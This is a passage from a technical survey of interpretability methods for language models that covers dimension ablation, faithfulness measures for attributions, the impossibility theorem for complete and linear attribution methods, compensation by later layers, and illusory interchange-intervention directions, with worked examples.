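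Choosing dimensions at random can't by itself explain the contrast. If a model has two critical dimensions, deleting a random half removes at least one of them about 75% of the time. Zeroing a random half of Qwen's dimensions in every layer should therefore usually break the model, even though most dimensions are harmless to remove individually.

The effect of removing half the dimensions also depends on the task. Takeshita and colleagues deleted the first or last half of the final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, along with the matching part of the unembedding matrix. Qwen's score on MMLU fell from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 76.6% to between 1% and 5%, and Llama's fell from 76.4% to about 1%.

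A model answers an MMLU question by choosing one of four letters, but to solve a mathematics problem it must get many tokens right in a row. If a model with half its state got each token right 97% of the time, it would write a 100-token solution without errors only about 5% of the time. On a third test, SQuAD 2.0, every shortened version of both models scored exactly 50.07, nearly as high as the full models. About half of that test's questions have no answer, so a model would probably get this score by never answering.

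### Consequences for a ranking

A dimension can be necessary for a task without being specific to it, because removing it may ruin every other task. Subtracting the damage to other tasks, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for attention heads, would help identify such dimensions. An interchange intervention, which replaces a dimension's value on one prompt with its value on another, would also help. An outlier dimension with the same value on both prompts would score zero, however much the model depends on it.

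Redundancy causes a different problem. When either of two dimensions is enough on its own, single ablation gives both a score of zero, as in the saturated example. A method that adds dimensions one by one ranks whichever it adds first near the top and the other near the bottom, even though this gap doesn't reflect a real difference between them.

We can still ask how many dimensions a task needs. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, define an "effective functional dimension" for this purpose. They average the absolute gradient of the output with respect to each dimension over a dataset, sort the averages $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots$ and add up those after the first $k$:

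$$\mathrm{Tail}(k)=\sum_{i>k}G_{(i)} .$$

The effective functional dimension is the smallest $k$ for which this tail is negligible. For averages of 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it is 2 if we ignore a tail of 20% and 3 if we ignore only 10%. The definition doesn't fix the threshold, and the count can change if we rotate the axes. The count also includes redundant dimensions separately if the output responds to each of them.

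Saadi and Wang tested the ranking on three language tasks by removing the top dimensions, the bottom ones or random ones. Removing the bottom half did little or no harm, removing top dimensions quickly lowered performance, and random removal fell in between. The ranking is therefore informative, even though it can't determine the order of interchangeable dimensions.

A list of dimensions that preserves performance should be compared with random sets of the same size, because those may preserve it just as well. Deleting the first half of Llama's final hidden state left its MMLU accuracy at 58.0%, and deleting the last half left it at 58.6%. The two remaining sets of 2,048 dimensions don't overlap. Anyone who claims that a particular set of 2,048 dimensions is important for MMLU should show that it does clearly better than either half.

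## What does it mean for an attribution to be faithful?

We can't judge whether a ranking of dimensions is faithful until we know what it is meant to show. For example, either half of Llama 3.1 8B's final hidden state is enough to keep most of its accuracy on MMLU. A ranking that puts the first half at the top is right if it is meant to show that those dimensions are enough, but mostly wrong if it is meant to show that the accuracy depends on them, because the other half does nearly as well.

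### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The top words of dimension 334 in Gemma 2 2B make it plausible that the dimension marks the topic, but they don't show that the model uses it that way.

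An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because they trust the sensible-looking highlights more, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when someone relies on the reasons themselves, as a judge might when reading why a model expects a defendant to reoffend. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

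Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that a test of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgments of an explanation's quality. It also shouldn't use human-provided correct answers, because we need to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) breaks this second rule by measuring how far the correct token leads, which matters on prompts where the model prefers another token.

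They also identify assumptions behind existing tests, without defending them. One is that two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. This would make every ranking of single dimensions unfaithful, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match produces a second model with the same predictions but a different ranking. That seems too strict for a claim about a model's internals, since ablation would confirm each ranking in the model it describes. The assumption makes more sense for explanations in terms of input words, which are the same for both models.

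Another assumption is that the parts of an input contribute independently. Embedding dimensions often don't, which is why the usual measures of faithfulness can disagree.

### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

All three measures were designed for input features such as words. To apply them to a hidden state $h$, we can treat the layers above $h$ as the model and the dimensions of $h$ as the input. Let $f(h)$ be the output we want to explain, such as the probability of the token that the model predicted.

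Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It treats the scores $\phi$ as a forecast of how the output will respond to changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb E_{I}\Big[\big(\phi\cdot I-[f(h)-f(h-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $I$ is a random change that we subtract from the hidden state, $\phi\cdot I$ is the predicted fall in the output, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. A lower score is better.

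The formula uses a rate per unit of change, but most attribution scores are contributions relative to a reference value. To get the rate, we divide each contribution by the dimension's distance from its reference value. In the earlier example without normalisation, the fourth dimension had a value of 8 and contributed 0.8 relative to zero, so its rate is 0.8/8 = 0.1. This correctly predicts that lowering the dimension by 0.5 lowers the output by 0.05. Using 0.8 as the rate would predict a fall of 0.4.

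The other two measures test a set of dimensions rather than their scores. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which annotators had marked the passages that support each answer. Let $R$ be the selected set, for example the top 20 dimensions in a ranking. Write $h^{R}$ for the hidden state that keeps the dimensions in $R$ and sets all the others to their reference values, and $h^{\setminus R}$ for the one that does the reverse. Then

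$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=f(h)-f(h^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=f(h)-f(h^{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency tests whether the selected dimensions are enough to support the output. If they are, the loss from keeping only those dimensions should be low. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the selected dimensions, in which case the loss from removing them should be high.

With words, researchers can delete the ones inside or outside the set. They can't delete a coordinate of a hidden state without changing the network, so both measures need a reference value to replace the coordinate's own. Researchers also have to choose a token position and, unlike with input words, which layers to reset. If we reset dimension 308 only at layer 20, later blocks can write to it again. Resetting it at every later layer too prevents this, and may give quite a different result.

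The measures also respond differently to a change of axes. If the random changes are equally likely in every direction, infidelity stays the same when we rotate the hidden state and the scores together. It therefore tests the scores together as a direction, so a good result doesn't show that single dimensions are the right units. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness do depend on the axes, because keeping dimension 308 preserves a different part of the hidden state after a rotation.

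MIB's faithfulness measure is sufficiency on a different scale, because both measure how much of the output remains when only the selected components are kept. If a circuit outperforms the full model, its loss is negative, and plain sufficiency, like CPR, counts that as better than a perfect match.

### A disagreement in three dimensions

When the output is a plain sum, keeping only a set of dimensions gives the same information as removing that set. In the four-dimensional example, the contributions were 3, 2, 1 and 0.8. For the first two dimensions, sufficiency is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and comprehensiveness is 3 + 2 = 5. The two measures add up to the total, 6.8, for any set, so the best set of a given size is the same on both.

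Now suppose dimensions *a* and *b* both indicate a singular subject, and the later layers need only one of them. The output is 0.6 if *a* or *b* or both are present, plus 0.4 if a third dimension, *c*, is present. A dimension is absent when it has its reference value. With all three present, the output is 1.

| Selected set | Output if we keep only the set | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output if we remove the set | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
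|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {a, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

{a} scores higher than {c} on sufficiency because *a* alone preserves more of the output. But {c} scores higher on comprehensiveness, because *b* makes up for the loss of *a* and nothing makes up for the loss of *c*. Using two dimensions doesn't resolve the conflict, since {a, c} is best on sufficiency and {a, b} is best on comprehensiveness.

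For a single dimension, comprehensiveness is the noising score, which is the drop when we replace that dimension's value on the actual prompt. Sufficiency ranks single dimensions in the same order as denoising, which restores one value on the contrasting prompt. So if a researcher ranks dimensions by noising and tests the ranking by keeping only the top few, the ranking may do badly even though every score is correct.

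Infidelity can rank two attributions differently depending on how many dimensions the random change removes. Single ablation gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 0, 0 and 0.4, while Shapley values give 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the change removes one dimension at a time, the ablation scores have a perfect infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. If it removes two at a time, the Shapley values still have 0.06, but the ablation scores have 0.12 because they predict no loss when *a* and *b* are removed together.

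### Can the purpose decide?

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) formally defines this kind of conflict. Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. The paper's proof uses one output with four features and three explanations. One explanation has a perfect infidelity of 0 but the worst sufficiency, because keeping its top two features preserves only 1 of the output's 20 units. A second explanation is best on sufficiency and a third on comprehensiveness.

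A single such case satisfies the definition, so satisfying it doesn't show how often the measures conflict in practice. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' comparison of attention-head rankings, which ranking scored best often depended on whether the test removed the top heads or kept them, which suggests that the conflict isn't rare.

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write every measure in one form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

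$$\mathrm{Faith}(e)=\mathcal A_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

To evaluate an explanation $e$, a researcher has to choose the comparisons $\nu$, the rule $\ell$ for which results count in its favour, and the method $\mathcal A$ for combining the results. The paper writes eight measures in terms of these three choices. The table lists four of the measures, adapted to hidden states.

| Measure | Comparison | What counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
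|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the hidden state | The scores predict the change in the output | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of a fixed size | Sets with higher total scores cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected dimensions | The output stays high | A single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected dimensions | The output falls | A single comparison |

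Even the first two measures can disagree, although both test numerical scores. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged but ruins a perfect infidelity.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three explanations for the variety of measures and argue for the third. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, or they might share an incomplete concept. All eight measures check a claim about the model against the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. The differences can't be measurement error, because the measures would still disagree if we computed each one perfectly. But the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify which claim to check. A list of features, for example, doesn't specify whether they are supposed to be necessary or sufficient.

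Shanklin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's purpose has to justify the choices made in computing it, and they test this on credit decisions. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to select those reasons by comparing the rejected applicant with one the lender would approve. In their illustration, the reference applicant was at the 75th percentile on every variable. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose supports a much weaker reference applicant, close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

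Knowing the purpose of an attribution helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But if two factors are present and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so this method attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which method to use.

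The right test for a ranking of dimensions depends on how the ranking will be used. Someone who wants to shorten stored vectors should test for sufficiency, because the dimensions they keep have to be enough on their own. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing dimensions needs comprehensiveness, and someone who plans small edits needs scores with low infidelity for edits of that size. But much interpretability research isn't aimed at any such use. A researcher who only wants to know how the model works has no practical purpose to decide between {a} and {c}, and should report both results, since the difference between them reveals the redundancy.

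### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose two general conditions instead. They work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B around these conditions. Under their definition, an attribution is faithful relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$ if it satisfies both:

- Agreement: for each intervention in the family, the scores predict the change in the output to within the tolerance, $|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$. Here $\Delta$ is the change we observe when we intervene, and $\hat\Delta$ is the change we calculate from the scores alone.
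- Validity: the model's training covered the kind of state that the intervention creates.

Agreement is close to infidelity, except that it limits the worst error rather than the average squared error. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* shows how demanding this is. Suppose any set of dimensions can be removed, and the scores must be within $\xi$ of the truth. Then *a* and *b* can each score at most $\xi$, because removing either alone changes nothing, but together they must score at least $0.6-\xi$. So $2\xi\ge 0.6-\xi$, and the tolerance can't be below 0.2. No attribution method that gives each dimension one score can do better, because *a* and *b* interact.

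*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attribution fails even with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Here, scores of 0.6 for {a, b} and 0.4 for *c* correctly predict the effect of removing either group or both. They can't predict the effect of removing *a* alone, and a hidden state with thousands of dimensions has too many possible groups to try them all.

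Normalisation can break agreement too, as it did when direct logit attribution gave the fourth dimension's contribution the wrong sign.

Steerling-8B avoids these problems by design. Just before the unembedding matrix, a module represents the hidden state in terms of labelled concepts. The logit is an exact sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder, so removing a concept's contribution lowers the logit by exactly that amount. The model is also trained to fill in hidden tokens, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. The attributions exactly match the effects of editing the concepts, but they don't explain how earlier layers compute those concepts. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain the whole model either. Jacovi and Goldberg would add that a claim of built-in interpretability also needs testing.

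Validity limits which edits an experiment can make, rather than how its scores turn out. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness leave that choice of edits to the researcher. For concepts, Madsen and colleagues require edits to stay within the range of values that the model has produced or that its training has sampled. The same rule for dimensions would exclude setting an outlier dimension to 0 if its value is always near 40. An interchange intervention meets this requirement more easily because its reference value comes from a real prompt. But a value that is normal for one dimension can still create an abnormal state. If two dimensions always have equal values, changing only one produces a combination that never occurred in training.

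The two conditions make it harder to leave Shanklin and colleagues' choices unstated, but someone still has to pick the family of interventions and the tolerance. The family matters because the ablation scores for *a*, *b* and *c* are exact for single removals but off by 0.6 if we may remove any set.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are popular partly because their scores are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this property doesn't help answer many of the questions people ask, such as whether slightly increasing a feature from its actual value would raise or lower the output.

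The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least some of the reference values lie outside the neighbourhood we are asking about.
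- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple behaviour outside it, made of two linear pieces.

We can see why it holds by comparing two models that use only dimension $j$, whose actual value is 1 and whose reference value is 0. In the first model, the output equals the value. In the second, the output rises from 0 to 1.1 as the value goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls to 1 when the value is 1 and to 0.9 when the value is 1.1. Increasing the dimension slightly from its actual value therefore raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

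Linearity lets us ignore the other dimensions, and completeness then requires the score of dimension $j$ to equal the total change in the output. That change is 1 in both models, so dimension $j$ gets the same score in both, even though the answers to our question are opposite.

The general proof works the same way. We choose any behaviour near the actual value and any score, then bend the function outside that neighbourhood until its average over the reference values differs from the actual output by exactly that score. Some reference values must lie outside the neighbourhood so that bending the function can change this average, and the class of models must be rich enough to include the bent function.

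Now consider any rule that reads the score and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. If it answers "falls" with probability $p$ when it sees a score of 1, it is right about the second model with probability $p$ and right about the first with probability $1-p$. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models whose output rises, and sensitivity its lowest chance among models whose output falls. Then

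$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than ignoring the score and guessing.

The plain gradient is not complete and does not depend on the reference value. It distinguishes the two models because it is 1 in one and −1 in the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes.

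The theorem is about the worst case over a whole class of models, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients fails on a particular one. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a counterexample always exists, and they would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough. Bilodeau and colleagues provide some evidence of that kind by proving that, for a random family of simple curves, the sign of any complete and linear score is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases.

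They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the scores predicted how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used version of Shapley values, did about as well as guessing. Gradient-based and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiments did not involve language models or hidden states.

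How well the theorem applies to hidden states probably depends on the layer. At the last layer, the logit is a weighted sum apart from the normalisation, so the possible functions are too limited to satisfy the second assumption. Halfway up the model, the remaining layers form a large non-linear network. Bilodeau and colleagues show that piecewise-linear networks satisfy the assumption if they are large enough, and these remaining layers are probably flexible enough too. The first assumption fits hidden states better than words, because a dimension's value can vary continuously.

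Other papers describe the theorem loosely. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. But integrated gradients is complete and linear, and the theorem shows that meeting both requirements doesn't answer the user's question. *Sum-of-Parts* presents it as the unsurprising result that linear models can't capture very complex ones. But in the theorem, "linear" refers to how the method assigns scores, and a line with a single bend is enough for a counterexample.

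### Does optimising the task avoid the theorem?

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, which learns its ranking by training. The formal reason is that the method is neither complete, since its scores don't have to add up to the change in the output, nor linear. When run on a single component, it gives a score of zero whatever the model does. A linear method that did this would also have to give zero to every component of a sum, which Matryoshka attribution doesn't do.

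They consider the other reason more important. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the task and then using a method that "directly optimizes the task", and Matryoshka attribution lets the researcher choose the loss it minimises.

A method can fall outside the theorem and still have the weakness the theorem describes. To extend the example, let the output be $g(x_1)+g(x_2)$, with both actual values at 1 and both reference values at 0. Matryoshka attribution starts both scores at zero, and each update depends on how a dimension compares with the average. The two dimensions have identical roles, so neither is ever above or below the average, and both scores stay at zero whether $g$ is the straight line or the bent one. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether increasing $x_1$ slightly would raise or lower the output, and the same inequality holds for Matryoshka attribution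 in any class that contains both models.

The reference values are a problem here for the same reason as in the theorem. Matryoshka attribution trains on the full range of blends between the contrasting prompt and the actual one, so the model's behaviour far from the actual values affects the scores.

The second reason holds for the question the method trains on, namely which components to keep so that the correct token stays ahead when the other components take their contrasting values. Training doesn't guarantee the best answer, but anyone can check it by keeping those components and running the model on new prompts. Even for this question, optimising the task directly brings little advantage on some measures. Integrated gradients did almost as well as Matryoshka attribution on compactness for attention heads and MLP blocks, although the theorem covers integrated gradients and not Matryoshka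 attribution. A method can evidently find useful sets of components even if it can't predict small local changes.

A researcher with a different question needs a different loss, and often doesn't need an attribution method. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly instead. To find out whether slightly raising dimension 308 would favour "has" on one prompt, we can run the model once as it is and once with the higher value.

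## How can a test of faithfulness mislead?

We can check a ranking by changing a value and running the model again. This measures an effect instead of estimating it, but the result also depends on which value we insert, how later layers respond to it and what we compare it with. Any of these can let a bad ranking pass or make a good one fail.

### Values the model never meets

Suppose a dimension is 10 after singular subjects and −10 after plural ones, so its average over a balanced set of prompts is 0. Replacing its value with the average is then the same as replacing it with zero, and gives the later layers a number they never received in training. If the output gets much worse, we can't tell whether it depended on the information in that dimension or whether the unfamiliar value caused the failure. A value from another prompt is either 10 or −10, which is at least normal for this dimension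 considered alone.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer averages and resampled values (values from other prompts) to zeros or random noise for this reason. They also note that these replacements remove less, because whatever is constant across the prompts stays in place. One of their examples is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of from training. It reads a string and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses the connection between the input and the second attention layer only for the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every string, so resampling this connection changes nothing and makes it seem irrelevant, while setting it to zero removes the positions and makes it seem essential. The answer we want depends on whether working out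 positions counts as part of the task.

Resampled values are also noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced each layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. On average this brought the layer's direct contribution to about zero, but the effect varied a lot between replacements.

Retraining can remove the doubt about strange inputs. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model without them and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model never had those features, so their absence isn't unusual for it, but it may not depend on the same features as the original. Removing BERT's two outlier dimensions after fine-tuning lowered its score by 27.9 points, compared with 1.4 points when they were removed before fine-tuning. A retraining test would therefore make them look unimportant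 even though the finished model depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their general formula because it changes the model, and the formula covers only tests of a fixed model.

Madsen and colleagues train the model on text with some tokens masked, so it can be tested on inputs with missing words without retraining. The nearest equivalent for a hidden state is dropout, which sets random dimensions to zero during training. But dropout would probably also encourage the model to keep several copies of the same information, so the ranking would describe a different model from the one trained without dropout.

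### The same circuit with a different score

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small. On a prompt like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". To test the circuit, they kept it and replaced every other component's output with its average over prompts that mention three different names. The circuit preserved 87% of the correct name's lead. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes.

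| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections between components instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Use resampled values instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

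Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the circuit's own definition, which replaces connections at specific tokens, gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues note that such scores would have made the circuit far less convincing and might have led Wang and colleagues to include different parts.

The last row of the table concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Averaging the leads before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Prompts on which the full model's lead is close to zero can dominate the second figure, and a few actual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

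Even with a fixed procedure, scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50%. A circuit that scores 50% on half the prompts and 150% on the rest averages 100% but doesn't match the model on any of them.

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to test a circuit as they define it. This makes results comparable, but often more than one procedure is still defensible. For a ranking of dimensions, we can run several procedures and see which dimensions stay at the top.

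### Later layers that make up for the loss

McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct contribution to the output and the effect of removing the layer. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, removal had a smaller effect than the direct contribution, although it should have at least as large an effect because later layers also lose some of their input. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

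When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, the direct contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Many later MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, also lowered it less. In a made-up example, a layer contributes 3 to the logit, and removing it raises another layer's contribution from 1 to 2.5 and an opposing block's from −2 to −1.5. The logit then falls by only 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the effect measured by ablation is a third of the layer's direct contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. It occurred in a model trained without dropout, so training with parts of the network disabled can't be the only cause.

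Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything is repairing itself. On their account, a later unit $r$ responds to an ablation according to

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, or how far the ablation moves the upstream signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed coefficient that is at work with or without an ablation. Suppose a unit always writes −0.5 for each unit of upstream signal. It writes −1.5 when the signal is 3 and nothing when the signal is gone. The rise of 1.5 looks like repair, but the unit is doing what it always does. In four models from different families, 68 of the 81 downstream directions that they examined followed this law on a task about judging facts.

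A low score from ablating a single component can mean that the model normally cancels much of what the component adds, in which case the score correctly measures the component's net effect. It can also mean that the component is replaceable, because a backup takes over only after the ablation. Ablating the component by different amounts can help distinguish these cases, because the cancellation changes in proportion to the amount ablated and the backup's response may not.

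Removing several components together can expose backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for the name task in GPT-2 Small, where a few attention heads normally copy the correct name and others take over when those heads are removed. After removing the normal heads, the method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time on one set of new prompts and 93% on a second. When it started instead from sets of three wrong heads, at similar depths and whose removal did similar damage, it did so only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Normalisation didn't explain the 94.1% result, which rose to 98.3% when the divisor was fixed at its original value.

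It is hard to know which dimensions to remove together, because a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million pairs and more than 11 billion sets of three. Researchers can start with the top-ranked dimensions, but a dimension with a perfect backup may not be among them.

### An effect through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also change the output through something the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for interchange interventions on a direction $v$ of length 1, which give

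$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state on the actual prompt and $h'$ the one on the contrasting prompt.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third unit passes the input's value to the output.

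For the input 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching from the input 5 along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units equally, changes the state to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. Along the patched direction, the inputs differ only because of the disconnected unit, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant one.

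Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. On the name task, the model has to keep track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They used gradient descent to find two directions that each make the model behave as if the names had swapped places, one among the neurons of the MLP block in layer 8 and one in the residual stream after that layer.

| What they patched | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions that switched to the other name |
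|---|---|---|
| Learned direction among the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction among the neurons removed nearly half of the lead, while patching all of the neurons, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. The block turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on its output. A search therefore has many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues test for this by dropping the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. Here most of the effect vanished, which suggests that the disconnected part supplied the signal.

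Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they take the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), and keep the part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so by this test the true carrier would count as an illusion.

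That calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect stretching it to length 1 to strengthen their case, but this makes the output 5, which restores the whole effect. The active part of the illusory direction points the same way, so it passes the test too. Because the small network outputs a single number, the test can't distinguish the two directions there. It is more informative for GPT-2's MLP block, which outputs 768 numbers.

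Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The direction among the MLP neurons switched only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets about 92% of the prompts right, and they read this as a failure to find anything. They add that the correct name's lead can fall a lot without changing the model's answer. If the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the model still picks it. Such near-ties aren't typical of the task, where the average lead corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with a 50% effect would together change the answer. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for any other fact.

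The two groups also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues think that hidden states naturally vary in directions that have no effect on later layers, and that an intervention which uses this variation reveals a fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between illusory and true directions is artificial in their small network, because rotating the hidden units gives the illusory direction the role of the true one. They reply that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Both groups nevertheless agree that GPT-2 stores the position of the names in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues could switch the model's answer 70% of the time by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% of the time by intervening on the MLP neurons.

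Single dimensions can cause the same confusion without any search. Suppose dimensions *a* and *b* are always equal, both 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and the later layers compute 3*a* − 3*b*, which is 0 on every real prompt. Replacing *a* alone in a singular prompt with its value from a plural prompt gives −6, so *a* looks important, even though each dimension still has a value that occurs on real prompts. Replacing both *a* and *b* gives 0 again. We could say that both dimensions contribute and cancel, or that neither contributes. Patching the whole hidden state at least shows whether the property reaches the output from there.

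### Controls that a bad ranking should fail

Removing almost any list of dimensions has some effect, so researchers compare the list with random ones of the same size. This control is often too easy to beat. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, the size of a dimension's values was enough to identify most of the dimensions whose removal did damage, so sorting by size alone would easily beat a random ranking. A fairer control draws random dimensions with similar average magnitudes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a matched control for attention heads, searching 5,000 wrong sets for the 16 that best matched the real one. We can also rotate the hidden states at random and rank the new coordinates. If a few of them account for as much of the output as the top original dimensions do, the original axes aren't special.

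Madsen and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which random baselines for sparse autoencoders matched fully trained autoencoders on probing and editing tests.

Another control is to give the model random weights and compute the ranking again. If the ranking hardly changes, it reflects the architecture or the input rather than what the model learned. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that a then-popular class of pixel-scoring methods gave similar scores whether or not the model had been trained. This control catches only one kind of failure, because a method that returns a new random order every time would pass it.

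Probes need a control for memorisation. We can give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If its accuracy is high, the probe can memorise words, as Antverg and Belinkov found for the Gaussian probe. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes recovered information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings. A probe that can't learn random labels may still detect a property that the model doesn't use, so this control can't replace an intervention.

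### Fresh prompts and repeated runs

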